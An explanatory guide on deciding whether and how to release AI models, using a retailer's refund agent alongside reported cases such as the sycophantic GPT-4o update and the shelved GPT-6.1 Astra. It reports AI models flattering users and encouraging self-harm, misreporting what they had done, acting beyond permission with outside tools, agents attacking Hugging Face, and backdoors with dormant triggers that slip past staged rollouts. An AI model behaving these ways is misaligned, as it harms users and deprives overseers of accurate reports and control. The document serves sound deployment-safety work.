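But accepting the fault means ignoring a pass mark that the retailer set to guard against this kind of reasoning. The record should still show that the agent failed the test. Someone outside the team should sign the exception, which should end on a set date, or sooner if wrong refunds reach a set number. The same reasoning wouldn't work if the agent had sent one customer's address to another, because monitoring can't undo the disclosure. The retailer would have to reject that agent or remove its access to other customers' records.

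OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model with critical abilities can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it first gave access to a limited set of organisations, and only a small group of trusted testers got the model's strongest hacking abilities, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. The early access was meant to let businesses fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

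OpenAI also accepted a known weakness in that model. According to its system card, the model's monitorability, meaning how easily overseers can tell what it is doing, had decreased. OpenAI monitors all traffic in which the model uses tools, which takes significant computing power. Even so, this weakness is awkward to accept, because monitoring is what makes it reasonable to accept other weaknesses.

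### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged self-harm is the best-documented case of a model being released despite a warning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. Willison (2025), who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared this one to a good report on a service outage.

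The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer to be told that they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

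- Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. No release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

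OpenAI released the update despite vague concerns about it, because the test results were good and users in the trial had liked it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because expert testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many models that turn out to be harmless, and a company that held back every such model would release very little. But OpenAI could have investigated before deciding. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so an obvious next test was to give the model a few hundred prompts in which users proposed bad ideas. The user trial couldn't show whether the model was too sycophantic, however many people took part, because flattered users are likely to give good ratings.

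The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as OpenAI intended. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and ChatGPT celebrated "the clean burn of hunger". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

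Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases over such problems even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. For the retailer, the easiest of these changes to adopt is the commitment on qualitative evidence. If two members of the complaints staff find the agent too eager to please, somebody should test for that before the release, for example with 50 customers who insist on a refund they aren't owed.

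### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision and dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model had been due in October, and it too surpassed earlier models in some respects, namely writing and completing difficult tasks without help.

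Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

These two faults also weaken the alternatives to rejecting the model. Monitoring is harder if an agent misreports its actions, and restrictions are less reliable if it tends to go beyond its instructions. A host could still check the tool logs and use controls outside the model to block actions, but OpenAI would have been releasing the model to many users whose systems it doesn't control.

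Unlike in 2025, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour and a predecessor to compare with, so it had identified and measured the concern before launch. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Jain also said development should be safe "whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". That applies to small hosts too, because an agent that staff are only trying out can still pay real refunds if somebody has connected it to the real payment system.

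OpenAI turned to later models instead of repairing and releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, though some reports, including Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the announcement. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests, but there is no comparable score for GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can tell how much the extra time contributed.

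Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The objection is strong for the most capable models, because the company that bears the cost of a delay also judges whether the delay is necessary. An outside authority would need access to the model similar to the company's, and enough experts to make use of that access. For a shop's refund agent, outside approval would cost more than it is worth, and a colleague with the right to refuse the release is a reasonable substitute.

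### Releasing in stages

In a staged rollout, the host gives the new model to a small share of users first and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a host receives 1,000,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the new model. A flaw that affects 1 request in 10,000 then appears about once a day. The chance that it appears at least once within three days is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%

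If monitoring notices only half of the cases, the host needs six days for the same chance of noticing one. In general,

days needed ≈ 3 / (daily requests × share of traffic × flaw rate × share of cases noticed)

The retailer receives 100,000 requests a day, so a 1% stage would have to last 30 days even with perfect monitoring. Starting with 10% of customers would take three days. For the larger host, three days at each stage would reveal the following:

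| Share of traffic | Requests in three days | Flaw likely to be noticed if monitoring catches every case | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 50% | 1,500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

Staff who notice a single odd refund may dismiss it as an accident and miss the flaw behind it. Even if monitoring caught every case, the larger host would need a little over six days at 1% to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three such refunds.

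A small first stage mainly limits the damage while people react. If the larger host released the model to everyone at once, the flaw would appear about 100 times a day, and staff with perfect monitoring would probably see it within the hour. If they then took 24 hours to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did, the flaw would affect about 100 more requests, compared with about one at the 1% stage.

A random group of customers provides better evidence than volunteers, who tend to be more patient and more interested in the technology than other customers. Keeping each customer on one version avoids confusing changes in the middle of a complaint, but it can hide a flaw that affects only a few people. If only 20 customers would trigger the flaw, a random 1% of customers includes none of them about 82% of the time, however long the stage lasts. Changing the group every few days reduces this risk.

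The formula also needs a realistic figure for the share of cases that monitoring detects. Suppose the retailer's only monitoring is a satisfaction score. Customers who get refunds they aren't owed will give high scores, so the share detected is close to zero and a longer rollout won't help. The retailer should have staff check a random sample of refunds against its rules.

This calculation fails for a dormant trigger, because the flaw rate is zero until the trigger occurs. An attacker who has planted a refund phrase has no reason to use it during a 1% rollout, when most messages still go to the old agent and staff are watching the new one closely, and can wait until the new agent serves everyone. If the trigger is a date, the agent may behave perfectly throughout the rollout and then misbehave for all customers on the same day. Thirty days without a flaw are hardly better evidence against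 such a backdoor than three, so limits on refunds should stay in place after the rollout ends.

### Going back to the previous version

Rollback means returning users to a version that worked before. The retailer should keep every part of that version, including the template, serving software, standing instructions and tool definitions. If it saves only the old weights and loads them with the new tools, it will run a combination that nobody has tested. Practising a rollback before release shows how long it takes.

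Stopping a model can be much faster than replacing it. In November 2026 OpenAI said it could halt the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The retailer can switch off the refund tool at once and let the agent keep answering questions while staff prepare the old version.

The host should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. One privacy leak might be enough, while the limit for wrong refunds could be five in a day. If staff check every refund and the agent makes 1.3 mistakes a day on average, it will reach that limit by chance about once every three and a half months. If the error rate triples, there is about a 70% chance that the agent will reach the limit within three days. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

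Going back to the old version doesn't undo what the new agent has done. The new agent may have paid refunds, sent emails or saved notes that the old agent will use as fact. The retailer should therefore log the model version with every request, so that staff can find the affected customers and notes. The old version may also have the same flaw, especially if the flaw is a backdoor that both versions inherited from the same base model. So the retailer also needs a way to work without any agent, such as a contact form that goes to staff.

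Customers who might still act on a wrong answer need to know what happened. A useful notice gives the dates, the kind of mistake and what the customer should do, such as stop using a kettle that the agent wrongly called safe. The law may also require a report to the authorities.

OpenAI didn't announce its GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes hadn't included enough information. It now publishes safety documents even for minor updates, and its *Deployment safety* page lists several for October 2026. These documents help hosts that use a model through an API, since an update can suddenly change their product. These hosts should ask the provider how long the previous version will remain available, because they can't keep a copy.

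### Recalling downloaded weights

A developer can roll back a model on its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in 2025 to run more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Samaa TV reported.

The developer can delete the files from the hub, publish a warning and offer a corrected version. Suppose 1,000 hosts run a faulty model, 60% of them see the warning within a month, and half of those replace it. At the end of the month, 700 hosts still run the faulty version, not counting fine-tuned and compressed copies under other names.

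Staged release works poorly for model weights because anyone in the first group can pass the files on. A developer can instead offer the model through its own API for a few weeks and publish the weights only if no serious problems appear. This would reveal common faults, but not what people can do with the model once they have removed its safeguards.

If the retailer passes its own fine-tuned model to franchise shops, it has to issue such warnings itself. It should then keep a list of who received which version, or run the model centrally and give the shops access to it.

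### The cost of waiting

Holding a model back can also do harm. If the current agent gets 4% of refunds wrong and the new one 2%, a 30-day delay at 200 refunds a day causes 120 wrong refunds that the new agent would have avoided. A team that makes this argument isn't necessarily putting profit before safety. The argument is weaker when the new model has a different and more serious fault, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger, because fewer wrong refunds don't make up for that harm.

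The costs are much larger for developers. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back a larger run until 28 August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the additional computing overhead in development at 20%, with customers likely to wait longer for new models.

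Meanwhile, competitors may continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, while both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But Anthropic may have been right about its measures, so its decision not to slow down doesn't prove that it gave in to commercial pressure.

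Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have explicitly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. One argument for it is that one company's restraint prevents little harm if people can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. But each company can cite another's release as a reason to lower its own requirements, and a competitor's weaker safeguards don't make a company's own model any safer for its users.

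A shop whose rival already has an AI agent can make the same excuse. It can relieve some of the pressure by releasing the parts that passed. The new agent could answer questions about products and deliveries this week, while staff continue to handle refunds and the team works on the failed test. A refusal should also come with a list of what has to change and a date for the next decision, so that the team uses the delay to fix the fault instead of arguing about the pass mark.
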